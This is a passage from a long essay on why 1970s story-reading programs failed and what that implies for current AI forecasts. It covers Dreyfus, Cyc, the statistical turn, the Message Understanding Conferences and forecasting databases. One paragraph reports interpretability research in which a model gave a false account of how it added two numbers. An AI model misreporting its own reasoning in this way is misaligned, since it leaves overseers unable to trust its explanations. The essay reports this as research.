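| Judge its effect | 75.6 | 58.5 | 71.4 |
| Match features with contexts | 47.0 | 52.8 | 71.4 |
| Explain a given connection | 91.0 | 78.2 | 100.0 |
| All eleven tasks | 69.7 | 65.6 | 74.7 |

Sui and colleagues stress that people beat the models on ten of the eleven tasks. That count compares the best model on each task with the best of three people, some of whom answered only a few questions of a given type. On one task their scores were 75%, 0% and 0%. The readers' average beat the best model overall, Microsoft's Phi-4, on only four tasks. So the models did about as well as trained readers, except at matching features with contexts, where they were clearly weaker.

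The format may have helped the models, since another language model wrote most of the wrong answers and two of the readers found the questions awkward. It also simplifies interpretation, because the answer counted as right is the one a student with a good mark had argued. The readers agreed only moderately with one another. Fish would probably say the test measures whether a reader belongs to a particular classroom. Still, recognising which of four readings a teacher would find most convincing is part of learning to interpret, and no program of the 1970s could have attempted it.

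### Whole novels

For longer works, researchers have tried to keep models from relying on what critics have written. Marzena Karpinska and colleagues (2024), in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, tested models on 67 novels, most of them newly published. People who had read the books wrote pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, and a model scored only if it judged both correctly. Guessing would get 25% of the pairs right. The best model, GPT-4o, got 55.8%, and its explanations were often wrong even when its verdicts were right.

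In *Too Long, Didn't Model* (2025), Sil Hamilton and colleagues asked seven leading models to summarise the plot of a novel, describe its fictional world and say how much time passed in the story. None remained reliable on texts longer than about 64,000 tokens. *Hamlet* would fit within that limit, but a long Victorian novel would exceed it.

*PRELUDE* (2025), by Mo Yu and colleagues, gave models an invented account of a character's earlier life and asked whether it was consistent with the original book. This task is closer to what critics do, because the answer usually depends on evidence scattered across the book. The models' answers scored more than 15 percentage points below people's. When the researchers also required sound reasoning, the gap grew to more than 30 points.

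Developers have since replaced the models in all these studies with much stronger ones, so the scores are a poor guide to what a model can do in late 2026. The finding about explanations is likely to remain a useful warning for longer, because a scholar who wants to know how a reader reached a conclusion can't learn that from a correct verdict with a bad explanation.

### Can a language model show how it reads?

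In 2025, Benzon asked ChatGPT to build a semantic network for Sonnet 129. According to *ChatGPT tries to create a semantic network model for Shakespeare’s Sonnet 129*, ChatGPT commented fluently on the poem and named ten researchers who had worked on such networks, all of whom Benzon knew, but its diagrams were not even superficially plausible. Benzon thinks it failed because people learn this skill by practice, and ChatGPT had only processed finished papers. He had needed most of a semester to learn it, during which he drew diagrams and Hays explained each week why they didn't work.

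His experiment was a single conversation, which he judged himself by comparing the results with a model of the poem he had spent months making. Most professors of English would also fail the task. A fairer test of his explanation would let a language model revise its diagrams over many rounds of criticism, as Hays let him do. The failure is also weak evidence about whether ChatGPT can follow the sonnet, since people read it for more than three centuries before anyone drew a semantic network.

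Whether a language model can do Prospero's job depends partly on whether scholars can examine how it reads, because Benzon wanted a trace of the reading. Engineers can record every calculation in a language model, but the record consists of billions of numbers with no labels such as "desire" or "shame". Asking the model to describe its reasoning is easier, but the description may be false. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic found that one of its models added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with an exact calculation of the last digit. When they asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in schools.

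The same researchers did recover part of a trace from a line of verse. They gave the model a line ending in "grab it" and studied how it composed a rhyming second line. They found internal activity corresponding to "rabbit", the second line's last word, before the model had written that line's first word. When they suppressed that activity, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". Benzon hoped for this kind of evidence, which identifies a step in the process and shows that changing the step changes the poem. The researchers reported that their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and most of those were far shorter than a sonnet.

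## Competing explanations of the failure

Work on programs that read stories did not end in a single year. Dyer published his book on BORIS in 1983, and Minsky, in *Unexpected problems with language machines*, recalled that young researchers kept developing programs for common sense until the mid-1980s. The field also did not shrink when the early hopes faded. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM), the historian Thomas Haigh reports that membership of SIGART, an American association for people interested in AI, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, a period that popular histories often describe as a collapse.

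Some of the ideas survive in ordinary software. Haigh's later column *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, points out that frames closely resemble object-oriented programming, which developed around the same time. A programmer defines a general class such as "account", and "savings account" inherits its features unless the programmer overrides them, much like a frame's default values. Search engines also store facts in semantic networks, on a scale Quillian could not have attempted.

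Nobody managed to get from demonstrations to general reading. SAM handled a story of nine sentences, and no program descended from it could follow an ordinary novel. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* reports that Minsky, who in 1967 had expected a solution within a generation, was by 1982 calling AI "one of the hardest" problems science had ever undertaken. A full account has to explain both why the programs could not be extended and why so many researchers had thought they would be. Most explanations deal with only one of these questions, so several could be right together.

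### Background that resists rules

Hubert Dreyfus thought the programs were bound to fail. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, blamed the field's confidence on its successes with simple tasks, together with a belief that harder tasks differ only in being more complex. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) quotes his description of the usual result: "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties". He developed the argument in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. It runs roughly as follows:

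1. People understand a sentence against a background of everyday know-how about tools, bodies and other people.
2. A symbolic program has to hold this background as facts, with rules for using them.
3. Every rule has exceptions that depend on the situation, so the program needs another rule to tell it what situation it is in.
4. That rule has exceptions too, and so on without end.
5. People escape the regress because they are already involved in the situation, with needs and skills of their own, and not because they have found a final rule.
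6. So no collection of facts and rules, however large, will supply the background.

Steps 3 and 4 overlap with the frame problem in AI, which has little to do with Minsky's frames. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) describes it as the difficulty of specifying in logic which effects of an action matter. If Ann carries her soup to another table, the bowl and spoon probably go with it, but the price stays the same. Whether the soup is still hot depends on how far she walked. A programmer can write a rule for each of these, but the program also needs a way to select which ones to check.

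Terry Winograd came to a similar view in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), which he wrote with Fernando Flores. In one of their examples, someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator. The other person says yes, then explains that it is in the cells of the eggplant. The answer is true by a dictionary definition of water. A programmer could restrict "water" to something a person can drink, but that definition would be wrong if the questioner had noticed damp on photographic plates stored in the refrigerator and wanted to find its source. Winograd and Flores concluded that no list of definitions would settle such cases in advance, and that programmers should build tools to help people work together instead of machines meant to understand them.

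If this explanation is right, each added rule should fix the case it was written for and then fail on the next one. This is roughly what happened with scripts, and Dreyfus predicted it before anyone had proposed them.

Dreyfus's opponents thought he didn't know what he was talking about. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Seymour Papert wrote that Dreyfus's facts were almost always wrong and that "he classifies as impossible programs a beginner could write". Papert had some grounds for this, since Dreyfus had emphasized how badly computers played chess and then lost to an MIT program in 1967. More recently, *A Historical Interaction between Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* (2022) criticizes Dreyfus for resting his case on nebulous terms from traditional philosophy.

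The regress is also a less serious problem than it looks. A program doesn't need a rule for every possible situation if a few levels of rules cover nearly all the situations that come up, and people misjudge situations too. Dreyfus's argument can't be used to predict how far such a program would get before there were too many exceptions for it to handle, so someone had to try building one to find out.

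### Cyc, or too few facts

Douglas Lenat thought that programs failed at the limits of their knowledge because they had so little of it, and he spent almost forty years trying to enter the rest. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he began the Cyc project in 1984 to encode common sense in a machine. The name comes from "encyclopedia", although Cyc's staff mainly entered what encyclopedias leave out, such as the fact that a person can't be in two places at once.

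Lenat's position assumes that everyday knowledge is finite and that people can write it in a logical notation. It also assumes that the work gets easier, because a program with enough knowledge can acquire the rest by reading. The second assumption makes his theory testable, because if it is right, progress should be slow for some years and then speed up sharply.

Lenat planned Cyc as a ten-year project and expected it to be acquiring much of its new knowledge from text by about the mid-1990s. A 1986 estimate put the labour at 350 person-years and 250,000 rules, whereas Haigh reports that Lenat estimated about 2,000 person-years for an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge.

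In a demonstration from the mid-1990s, someone searched a picture library for happy people, and Cyc returned a photograph captioned "A man watching his daughter learn to walk". The request and the caption share no important words. Cyc connected them using rules that parents love their children, that learning to walk is a milestone, and that people are happy when someone they love reaches a milestone. This is the kind of inference that Charniak's story about Janet and the paints requires. But the same rules would also return a picture of a man in a prison cell watching his daughter's first steps on film, unless someone had added rules about prison.

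As Cyc's store of knowledge grew, it came to include statements that conflicted, such as "vampires don't exist" and "Dracula is a vampire." Lenat's group handled this by dividing Cyc into thousands of contexts, each consistent within itself, so that a program could reason about the novel in one and about Romania in another. But a reading program then has to choose the right context, just as FRUMP had to choose the right script.

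According to Haigh, Cyc now holds 30 million rules, about 120 times the 1986 estimate. The expected acceleration did not happen, and people kept entering the knowledge. Cyc did not become a general-purpose reader.

Outsiders have had few chances to test it. In 2003 Vulcan, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's company, gave three teams about 70 pages of a chemistry textbook to encode, then tested their programs on examination questions. The best program did about as well as a passing student. Cyc's entry came last, although its general knowledge should have given its team an advantage. Encoding the text cost roughly $10,000 a page.

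Some people who had believed in formalising common sense gave up earlier. In *A critique of pure reason*, McDermott (1987) reviewed a related effort to write down everyday physics in formal logic, which the British researcher Patrick Hayes had proposed in 1978. McDermott had done such work himself. He concluded that progress had been slight because very little everyday thinking is deduction, in which true premises guarantee the conclusion. Readers of the story about Ann, for example, conclude that she ate her soup, although no premises in the story guarantee it.

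The defense that Cyc's 30 million rules are still too few can't be refuted outright, but it becomes less convincing as the number grows. Language models vindicate Lenat's view that machines need an enormous amount of knowledge, since they answer common-sense questions well and evidently hold such knowledge, which the programs of the 1970s lacked. They also show that people didn't have to enter it by hand. In 2023, shortly before he died, Lenat and the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that the two approaches should be combined because people can inspect Cyc's chains of reasoning, a more modest role for Cyc than Lenat had in mind in 1984.

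### Learning from text instead

While Schank's students were writing scripts, Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM, which later built the dictation system Tangora, was working on speech recognition without trying to represent meaning. The group needed a great deal of machine-readable English for its word statistics, and this was hard to find at the time. According to Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*, the best source was IBM's own legal documents. The company had transcribed 100 million words of them while defending itself in antitrust cases.

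By 1984 the system could transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, though a mainframe took all night to process one sentence. Jelinek joked that it improved every time he fired a linguist. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) notes that Noam Chomsky's theories, which dominated linguistics for decades, contributed little to the success of language models. Yorick Wilks, who in 1977 had written that nearly all AI language programs emphasised knowledge, called the statistical approach "big data, small program". By about 1992 statistical methods were displacing hand-written rules in research on parsing.

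On this account, what people write reflects the knowledge a reader needs, and a program can acquire that knowledge by learning to predict words. Suppose the next word after "She put a thermometer in the soup and wrote down the" is "temperature". Training adjusts the program's settings slightly so that "temperature" becomes more probable in that context. After billions of such adjustments, the settings reflect what thermometers are for, although no programmer entered any facts about them.

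If that is what reading required, then nobody in the 1970s could have succeeded, whatever program they wrote. Training GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. The Carnegie Mellon computer that ran Harpy carried out about 400,000 instructions a second. Even if each instruction had done one of those operations, the training would have taken about 25 billion years, longer than the age of the universe. A model that needed a thousandth as many operations would still have taken 25 million years.

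Scale was only part of what was missing, though some people treat it as the whole explanation. In 2007 Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google built a statistical model for translation from about two trillion words and punctuation marks, several times as much text as GPT-3 later received. It couldn't answer questions about a story. It counted sequences of up to five words, so it could not use anything further back. It also stored the counts for each sequence separately, so many examples of "the soup was too hot" gave it no information about "the stew was too hot". A neural network represents "soup" and "stew" by similar lists of numbers, so much of what it learns about one applies to the other.

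The forecasters lacked ideas as well as computing power, though some of those ideas already existed. Frank Rosenblatt built a simple neural network in the late 1950s. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams publicised a practical way to train networks with several layers. But the AI textbooks of the period hardly mentioned the subject. Haigh quotes one from 1983 that dismissed it in two sentences, on the ground that no such attempt had succeeded. More interest in neural networks might have led to language models some years earlier, but it could not have produced them by 1980 with the hardware available.

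The success of language models supports this explanation more than any other, because they succeeded with the approach that should work if the explanation is right. But it doesn't explain why intelligent people looked at programs that handled nine sentences and thought the rest of language understanding was close.

### Misleading names and missing tests

Drew McDermott, himself an AI researcher, offered an explanation for the failure in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). The paper is partly a confession, and it attacked three habits.

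McDermott first criticized the habit of giving parts of programs names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL, which he called wishful mnemonics. A researcher who names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needs to prove. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood something. He thought the name of Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver had caused years of needless excitement, and he proposed renaming the program the "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

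The second habit was assuming that a program's internal notation should look like English, which made an English word and the symbol named after it seem to mean the same thing. The third was describing unfinished programs as if they existed. A student would get part of a system running, then write a thesis about the improved version he planned to build next. Later students avoided the problem because it looked solved, or tried to solve it, failed, and couldn't find out why. McDermott added that most AI researchers were responsible people.

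This is mainly an explanation of the forecasts. If it is right, programs should look much worse when outsiders choose the texts, and researchers who face such tests regularly should make more sober claims. LUNAR's trial with the geologists was unusual for its time. In 1987 the US Navy began the Message Understanding Conferences, later supported by DARPA, which made such trials routine.

The organisers gave every team the same sample reports and form to fill in. For a terrorist attack, the form had fields for details such as the date, the place, the type of attack, who carried it out and who was hurt. The teams then ran their programs on reports they hadn't seen. Recall is the share of the correct answers that a program found, and precision is the share of its own answers that were correct. If the answer key has 100 answers and a program gives 80, of which 48 are right, recall is 48% and precision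 is 60%. The organisers combined the two into a single score, F = 2PR / (P + R), which is 53% in this example.

Nancy Chinchor, who helped run the conferences, later tabulated the best results. The table gives approximate scores for English texts:

| Year | Subject of the reports | Filling in the whole form | Finding names, dates and amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Terrorist attacks in Latin America | 56% | Not tested |
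| 1993 | Joint business ventures | 53% | Not tested |
| 1995 | Changes of company managers | 56% | 96% |
| 1998 | Rocket and missile launches | 51% | 93% |

The subjects differed from year to year, so a fall of a few points means little. But after six years of work the scores for whole forms had not risen, while the scores for names had come close to the 97% or so that people achieved. To fill in the form, a program must decide whether the report describes a relevant event, who did what in it, whom each "he" refers to, and whether two sentences refer to the same event. A program that gets each of five such decisions right nine times in ten will get all five right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

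In 1991 SRI International, the former Stanford Research Institute, entered these tests with TACITUS, a program that tried to interpret each text through inference and took about 36 hours to process 100 reports. The next year it switched to FASTUS, which mostly matched patterns of words and skipped what it didn't need. FASTUS took about twelve minutes and did as well as most of the competing systems. DeJong had made much the same trade-off with FRUMP in the 1970s, but he had no shared test to measure what he lost or gained by it.

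Shared tests reduced the self-deception McDermott described, but they did not produce a program that could read. For some years they drew researchers away from the hard problem, because teams scored better by avoiding inference. Bad naming can't have been the programs' main obstacle, since renaming SAM's restaurant script G0034 would not have helped SAM handle a story in which a customer fainted.

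In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) extends McDermott's complaint about wishful names to benchmarks that researchers name after the skill they hope to measure. A good score on questions whose answers lay in a short passage led to headlines saying that computers were getting better than humans at reading. This criticism still applies despite the success of language models, because people can misjudge a strong system as easily as a weak one.

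### Money and institutions

In popular histories the villain is often James Lighthill, an eminent British applied mathematician. The Science Research Council, which funded most academic science in Britain, asked him to assess AI and published his report in 1973. He approved of work on industrial automation and of computer models of the brain, but opposed the attempt to join the two in a general science of machine intelligence. According to Haigh, the report's purpose was to justify taking money away from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. In August 1973 the SIGART Newsletter carried an item headed "SRC threatens British robot research".

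Lighthill also made a technical argument about what he called the combinatorial explosion. If each word has two possible meanings, a ten-word sentence has 1,024 combinations to consider, and a twenty-word sentence has more than a million. Methods that work on a small example can therefore fail on a slightly larger one. Programmers knew this and used knowledge to reduce the number of combinations, which is why they needed so much knowledge.

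The US Congress passed a law in 1973 that barred ARPA from funding research without direct military relevance. Until then, the agency had supported a few favoured laboratories without requiring them to compete formally or promise results. It then became more demanding, and the end of its speech programme in 1976 is consistent with that change.

A lack of money, however, would explain the failure to build reading machines only if it had ended research that was on course, and the dates don't support this. Schank's group built SAM, PAM, FRUMP and BORIS after Lighthill reported, largely with American defence money. In 1983 DARPA started its Strategic Computing programme on the mistaken assumption that existing methods for understanding language were ready for large-scale use once the hardware improved.

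By 1984 some researchers worried more about a glut. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel held at that summer's national AI conference. McDermott described a worst case in which the government programmes failed, every startup collapsed and nobody could get money for AI. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", and that he didn't think it very likely.

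Schank blamed the difficulty of the problems, not a lack of money. He told the same audience that an ARPA official had complained to him of having more money than there were scientists to spend it on. He also recalled that ten years before, Eugene Charniak had told him he was promising too much, and he had answered that he thought he could do it in ten years. "It's been ten years. I haven't done them," Schank said, adding that he might not manage it in fifty. So he had a date in private, as Benzon did, though he put none in print.

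By 1989 the computer maker DEC needed 59 technical staff to maintain its well-known expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists, and few other companies could afford that. DARPA had already dropped its plan for a self-driving military vehicle. The cuts of this period, known as an AI winter, followed disappointing results, so they probably did not cause the failure but prolonged it by discouraging students and closing projects.

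Schank complained at the panel that commercial money was drawing people away from science. He had firsthand experience, having started a company called Cognitive Systems in 1981, as Shwartz mentions in *AI Meets Natural Stupidity Revisited*. Minsky and others were still making a similar complaint 27 years later, when MIT Technology Review's *Unthinking Machines* (2011) reported their call for research driven by curiosity instead of narrow applications. The complaint has not held up very well, because companies with products to sell built the large language models, at a cost no university could have met. But the neural networks inside those models came largely from academics who had worked on an unfashionable subject for decades with modest grants.

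### Whether Dreyfus was right

Schank, Minsky, Michie and Lenat all believed that a machine could read only if people first wrote down what it needed to know. The success of language models is strong evidence against that belief. People still disagree about what the models' success means for Dreyfus's views, partly because he made more than one claim.

Hubert Dreyfus said that hand-written facts and rules would not supply the background needed for ordinary reading. That looks correct, or at least nobody has shown otherwise. He did not rule out every other kind of machine, and in 1965 he quoted with approval Claude Shannon's remark that translation might need a different type of computer.

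But in a new introduction to his book in 1992, Dreyfus argued more specifically that a neural network would have to share people's needs, desires and emotions, and have a body much like theirs, before it could learn from experience to generalise as they do. Language models have no bodies and, as far as anyone can tell, no hunger, yet they interpret a question about water in the refrigerator the way a thirsty person means it. Dreyfus's defenders can reply that the models learned from text written by people with bodies, and so draw on the background of human experience without having it themselves. Even if that is true, it would mean that a machine can get by without having that background itself, which Dreyfus did not expect.

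Several recent papers argue that Dreyfus's criticism still applies in another form. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) admits that he was partly wrong about the engineering and that deep learning escapes the trap of rules. It draws on Martin Heidegger, whose philosophy Dreyfus also used, to claim that the field has fallen into a new trap, "optimization as ontology". Roughly, the machine has nothing at stake in the world and treats it only as something to fit with numbers. In *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, Martin and Williams (2025) also apply Dreyfus's critique to the latest systems, although their title allows that people might do more with such tools than the tools can do alone.

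The most concrete evidence on this side is that language models produce false statements in a confident tone. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) attributes this to how the models are built. Haigh gives an example in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, published in Communications of the ACM. In a well-known puzzle, a game-show host opens one of three doors to reveal a goat and lets the player change doors. Haigh altered the puzzle so that the player could switch only to the open door, and ChatGPT advised making the switch, which would win the player the goat.

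The model he used is now old, and one kind of error can have many causes. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the problem to scoring. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so developers end up rewarding guesses. If this explanation is right, better scoring should reduce the errors a good deal, but it shouldn't help much if the errors come from having no stake in the world. This is one of the few places where the two sides seem to predict different things.

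On the other side, *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines two common arguments for denying that language models have minds. The first is that their abilities break down on unusual cases, and the second is that their training explains their behaviour without reference to beliefs. It finds neither decisive, and argues that people may reasonably credit the models with undemanding mental states such as knowledge while staying much more careful about consciousness. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), arguing that systems like ChatGPT fully understand what they read. Schuering and Schmid revisit Dreyfus more sympathetically in *What Can Computers Do Now?*, but they too say that recent AI has exceeded even optimistic forecasts.

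Dreyfus was early to identify what was probably the main reason scripts and frames didn't grow into a general reader. But more and more of his book's predictions about what digital computers would be able to do proved wrong as the decades passed. His remaining claim is that a machine may answer every question about a story and still not understand it, because it has no life in which the story matters. Like Searle's argument, this claim has no bearing on why the programs of the 1970s failed.

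## What failed predictions show about later ones

An AI timeline is a forecast of when a stated AI capability will exist. Some current timelines are very short, and people who doubt them often point to the failed forecasts of the 1960s and 1970s. Their argument has four steps:

1. Leading AI researchers once predicted with confidence that machines would match people within a few decades.
2. They were wrong.
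3. People who now expect such machines soon resemble them.
4. So everyone else should discount today's short timelines.

Past failures can justify giving a forecast less weight, but they can't justify assuming that the predicted machine is far away. Every forecast that a computer would become chess champion by some date before 1997 was wrong, and would also have been wrong if the first such champion had arrived in 2097. A run of missed deadlines mostly shows that the forecasters couldn't tell when the machine would come.

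### How confident the experts were

The field's founders were confident, but Muehlhauser found little of that confidence in print after about 1973. He sorted 65 published forecasts of human-level AI, roughly a machine that can do mental work as well as an adult. Only five came from the earliest AI scientists, and only three were made between 1971 and 1992. Hans Moravec made two of those three and David Waltz made the other, and both calculated when computers would match an estimate of the brain's processing power. Muehlhauser thinks the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems. Even then, Patrick Winston of MIT told *Fortune* in 1982 that researchers had once exaggerated more and more to get funding, and that he feared another disappointment.

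The 1972 poll of computer scientists also suggests that the profession was not uniformly overconfident. Katja Grace of AI Impacts points out in *Michie and overoptimism* (2015) that the poll's median answer was fifty years, longer than the median in almost every survey since, which is usually thirty to forty. Some respondents who meant thirty-five years may have chosen fifty because the poll offered only about five answers. But it had 63 respondents by her count, while the largest collection of published predictions has only eleven other predictions from before 1980.

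People who publish predictions also tend to be more optimistic than people who answer surveys. AI Impacts estimates the difference at roughly a decade. The first step of the argument therefore holds for Simon, Good and Minsky, but not for the profession as a whole.

It is harder to say whether an outsider could have known whom to believe. Muehlhauser guesses that with fewer than 15 hours of study, mostly spent talking to optimists, he might have shared their hopes. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce, especially after 1965, when he could have read Dreyfus. He admits he can't be sure, since he knows how the predictions turned out.

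*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) is less reassuring. It examines the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project, which said that ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems that included getting machines to use language. The four organisers were extremely well qualified. They divided the problem into parts, built on earlier results and knew that a program couldn't try every possibility. Computers were already doing mathematics that few people could do, and nobody had good reason to think that parsing English would be much harder.

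Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a sensible observer would have trusted the organisers over Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, and would have been wrong. This is compatible with Muehlhauser's guess, because by 1965 an observer could also have looked at ten years of trouble with machine translation.

### Errors of date, method and definition

Simon was wrong about when a machine would become chess champion, predicting ten years when it took forty. He was right that a machine could do it and partly right about how, since Deep Blue relied heavily on searching through possible moves, an approach he already knew. By 1967 people had good reason to distrust his dates, but no good reason to conclude that a machine would never be champion.

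Errors of this kind don't make a short timeline long. If someone predicts in 2026 that a machine will arrive in 2030, and underestimates the wait by a factor of four as Simon did, the machine will arrive in 2042. One forecast isn't enough to establish a correction factor, but an employer or a government would still want to plan for a machine arriving in 2042.

Lenat was wrong about the method by which machines would gain common sense. His staff and their successors entered far more rules than the early estimate called for, but Cyc never began to acquire most of its knowledge by reading. Machines learned to answer common-sense questions by a different method. Michie made the same mistake when he said that only knowledge-based systems could translate. Someone who saw in 1995 that Cyc was failing would have been right to give up on hand-written rules, but not on machines with common sense.

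A poorly defined term can make a forecast impossible to score. The "automated inquiry system" in the 1973 Delphi study could have meant something like LUNAR, which already existed, or something like ChatGPT, which was about fifty years away.

Muehlhauser met this problem repeatedly when he tried to measure the accuracy of old forecasts on many subjects. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he gives the example of a 1964 forecast that a central store of data "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. It came true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means access for thousands, millions or billions of people. By contrast, anyone can check a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000.

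He also found that forecasters rarely gave a probability, which makes their records hard to judge. If half of someone's predictions come true, that is a good record if they claimed to be 50% sure but a bad one if they claimed 90%. He concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from these old exercises. The second step of the argument is therefore true of the boldest forecasts that gave dates, but nobody has a reliable figure for how wrong the field was overall.

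### Armstrong and Sotala's database

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known attempt to compare old and new forecasters. It uses a collection of 257 predictions about AI that two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found by searching the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 included a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range.

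They expected poor results because earlier research had found that experts judge well when they repeat the same task and soon find out whether they were right. Someone who predicts human-level AI may never find out, unlike a weather forecaster, who finds out the next day.

Predictions of human-level AI made around the same time often differed by fifty years, so most of them had to be badly wrong. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 put its arrival 16 to 25 years ahead. A forecaster who chooses such a date can claim to work on something important and will probably have retired before anyone can check. The data did not support another popular theory, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 predictions for which the forecaster's life expectancy could be estimated, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

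Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions, a widely noticed result that came from misreading a column in their own spreadsheet. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), Grace showed that the column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of a model or an argument, and that no column recorded who was an expert. Good, Moravec and Ray Kurzweil each appeared on both sides of the comparison, and Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the *Life* article about Shakey, appeared among the experts. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title and noted that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

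Armstrong sorted the predictions again, by the forecaster's field. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) researchers work specifically on building a machine with general abilities.

| Forecasters | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

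The people who expected AI soonest were those who had chosen to work on it, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* suggests that one reason is that people who think a goal is within reach are more likely to make it their career. A field's experts would then be too optimistic on average, even if each of them is honest. AI Impacts thinks this bias could amount to decades.

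Armstrong and Sotala also found in 2012 that the 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like all the others, and inferred that recent forecasters might be making the old mistakes. This comparison is biased because the predictions that have already failed are bound to be those that forecast a short wait. Suppose that in 1960 ten people had predicted human-level AI in 10, 20, 30 years and so on up to 100. By 2012 the five shortest predictions would have failed and the other five would still be open. The failures would look rash as a group, even though the ten people had no shared tendency to predict early dates. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains how this bias distorts the comparison.

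A fairer test compares all the predictions from each period. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, forecasts made before 2000 and later ones, at least those up to 2012, put human-level AI a similar number of years away, though the six from before 1980 were probably more optimistic. This similarity doesn't show whether older and newer forecasters had equally good grounds for their predictions.

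### Evidence then and now

Forecasters in the 1970s mostly had single demonstrations to go on, such as Winograd's published conversation with SHRDLU or SAM's nine-sentence story. Each program's builders usually chose the material, and later programs handled different material, so nobody could compare results over time to see how fast the field was moving.

Researchers now give many systems the same tests. One test, MMLU, has multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects. When it appeared in September 2020, most models scored little better than the 25% expected from guessing, and GPT-3 scored 44%. By June 2022 the best score was 68%, and in 2023 GPT-4 reached 86.4%, close to the level of specialists in each subject.

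The research organisation METR uses a measure that is closer to work. It records how long skilled people take to do various tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put this length at three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) gave at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, although METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks.

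Outsiders also use language models constantly. The geologists in Houston put 111 requests to LUNAR in 1971, which was an unusually open trial for the time. Language models now receive far more than that every second, on subjects their developers never planned for, so rehearsal by the developers cannot explain their performance.

Forecasts still have some of the old weaknesses. Companies that predict rapid progress are often raising money, as the applicants to ARPA were. Test questions leak into training data, and a high score may not mean that a model has the skill the test is named after. Opinions about the distant future are also still unstable. In 2016 Grace asked AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2061. When she asked the same about every occupation, it was 2138. Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*,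 compares this to opinion polls in which people who have never thought about a question answer differently if a word changes.

The third step of the argument is therefore only partly right. Today's forecasters share some of the old incentives and are just as vague about what human-level AI is. But they have much better evidence about what machines can do now and how quickly that is changing.

### The first-step fallacy

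Better evidence about the present can still mislead people about the future. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), Dreyfus credits Bar-Hillel with identifying the mistake behind early optimism about AI. Someone who calls a success a "first step" assumes that there is a last step and that the same path leads to it, but the success does not guarantee either.

Adding to SHRDLU step by step turned out not to lead to ordinary conversation. Each block and verb that a programmer added made SHRDLU better at its own world, but a general reader needed knowledge that nobody could supply piece by piece. In 1979, DeJong complained about claims that a program needed only more vocabulary, which also assumed that such additions would be enough.

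Some extrapolations are still reasonable, since people have forecast the speed of computer chips quite successfully for decades. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress that comes from "grind", meaning more work and money, from progress that needs a new insight. People can predict grind fairly well but not insight, which is why mathematicians seldom say when someone will prove a famous conjecture. Anyone who forecasts from a trend therefore has to show that more work and money will be enough to produce the predicted result.

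Even if Moravec and Waltz had predicted the speed of computers perfectly, they would have needed a separate argument that people would know how to program them. Running SAM on a computer a million times faster, for example, would not have helped it with a story about a guest who faints.

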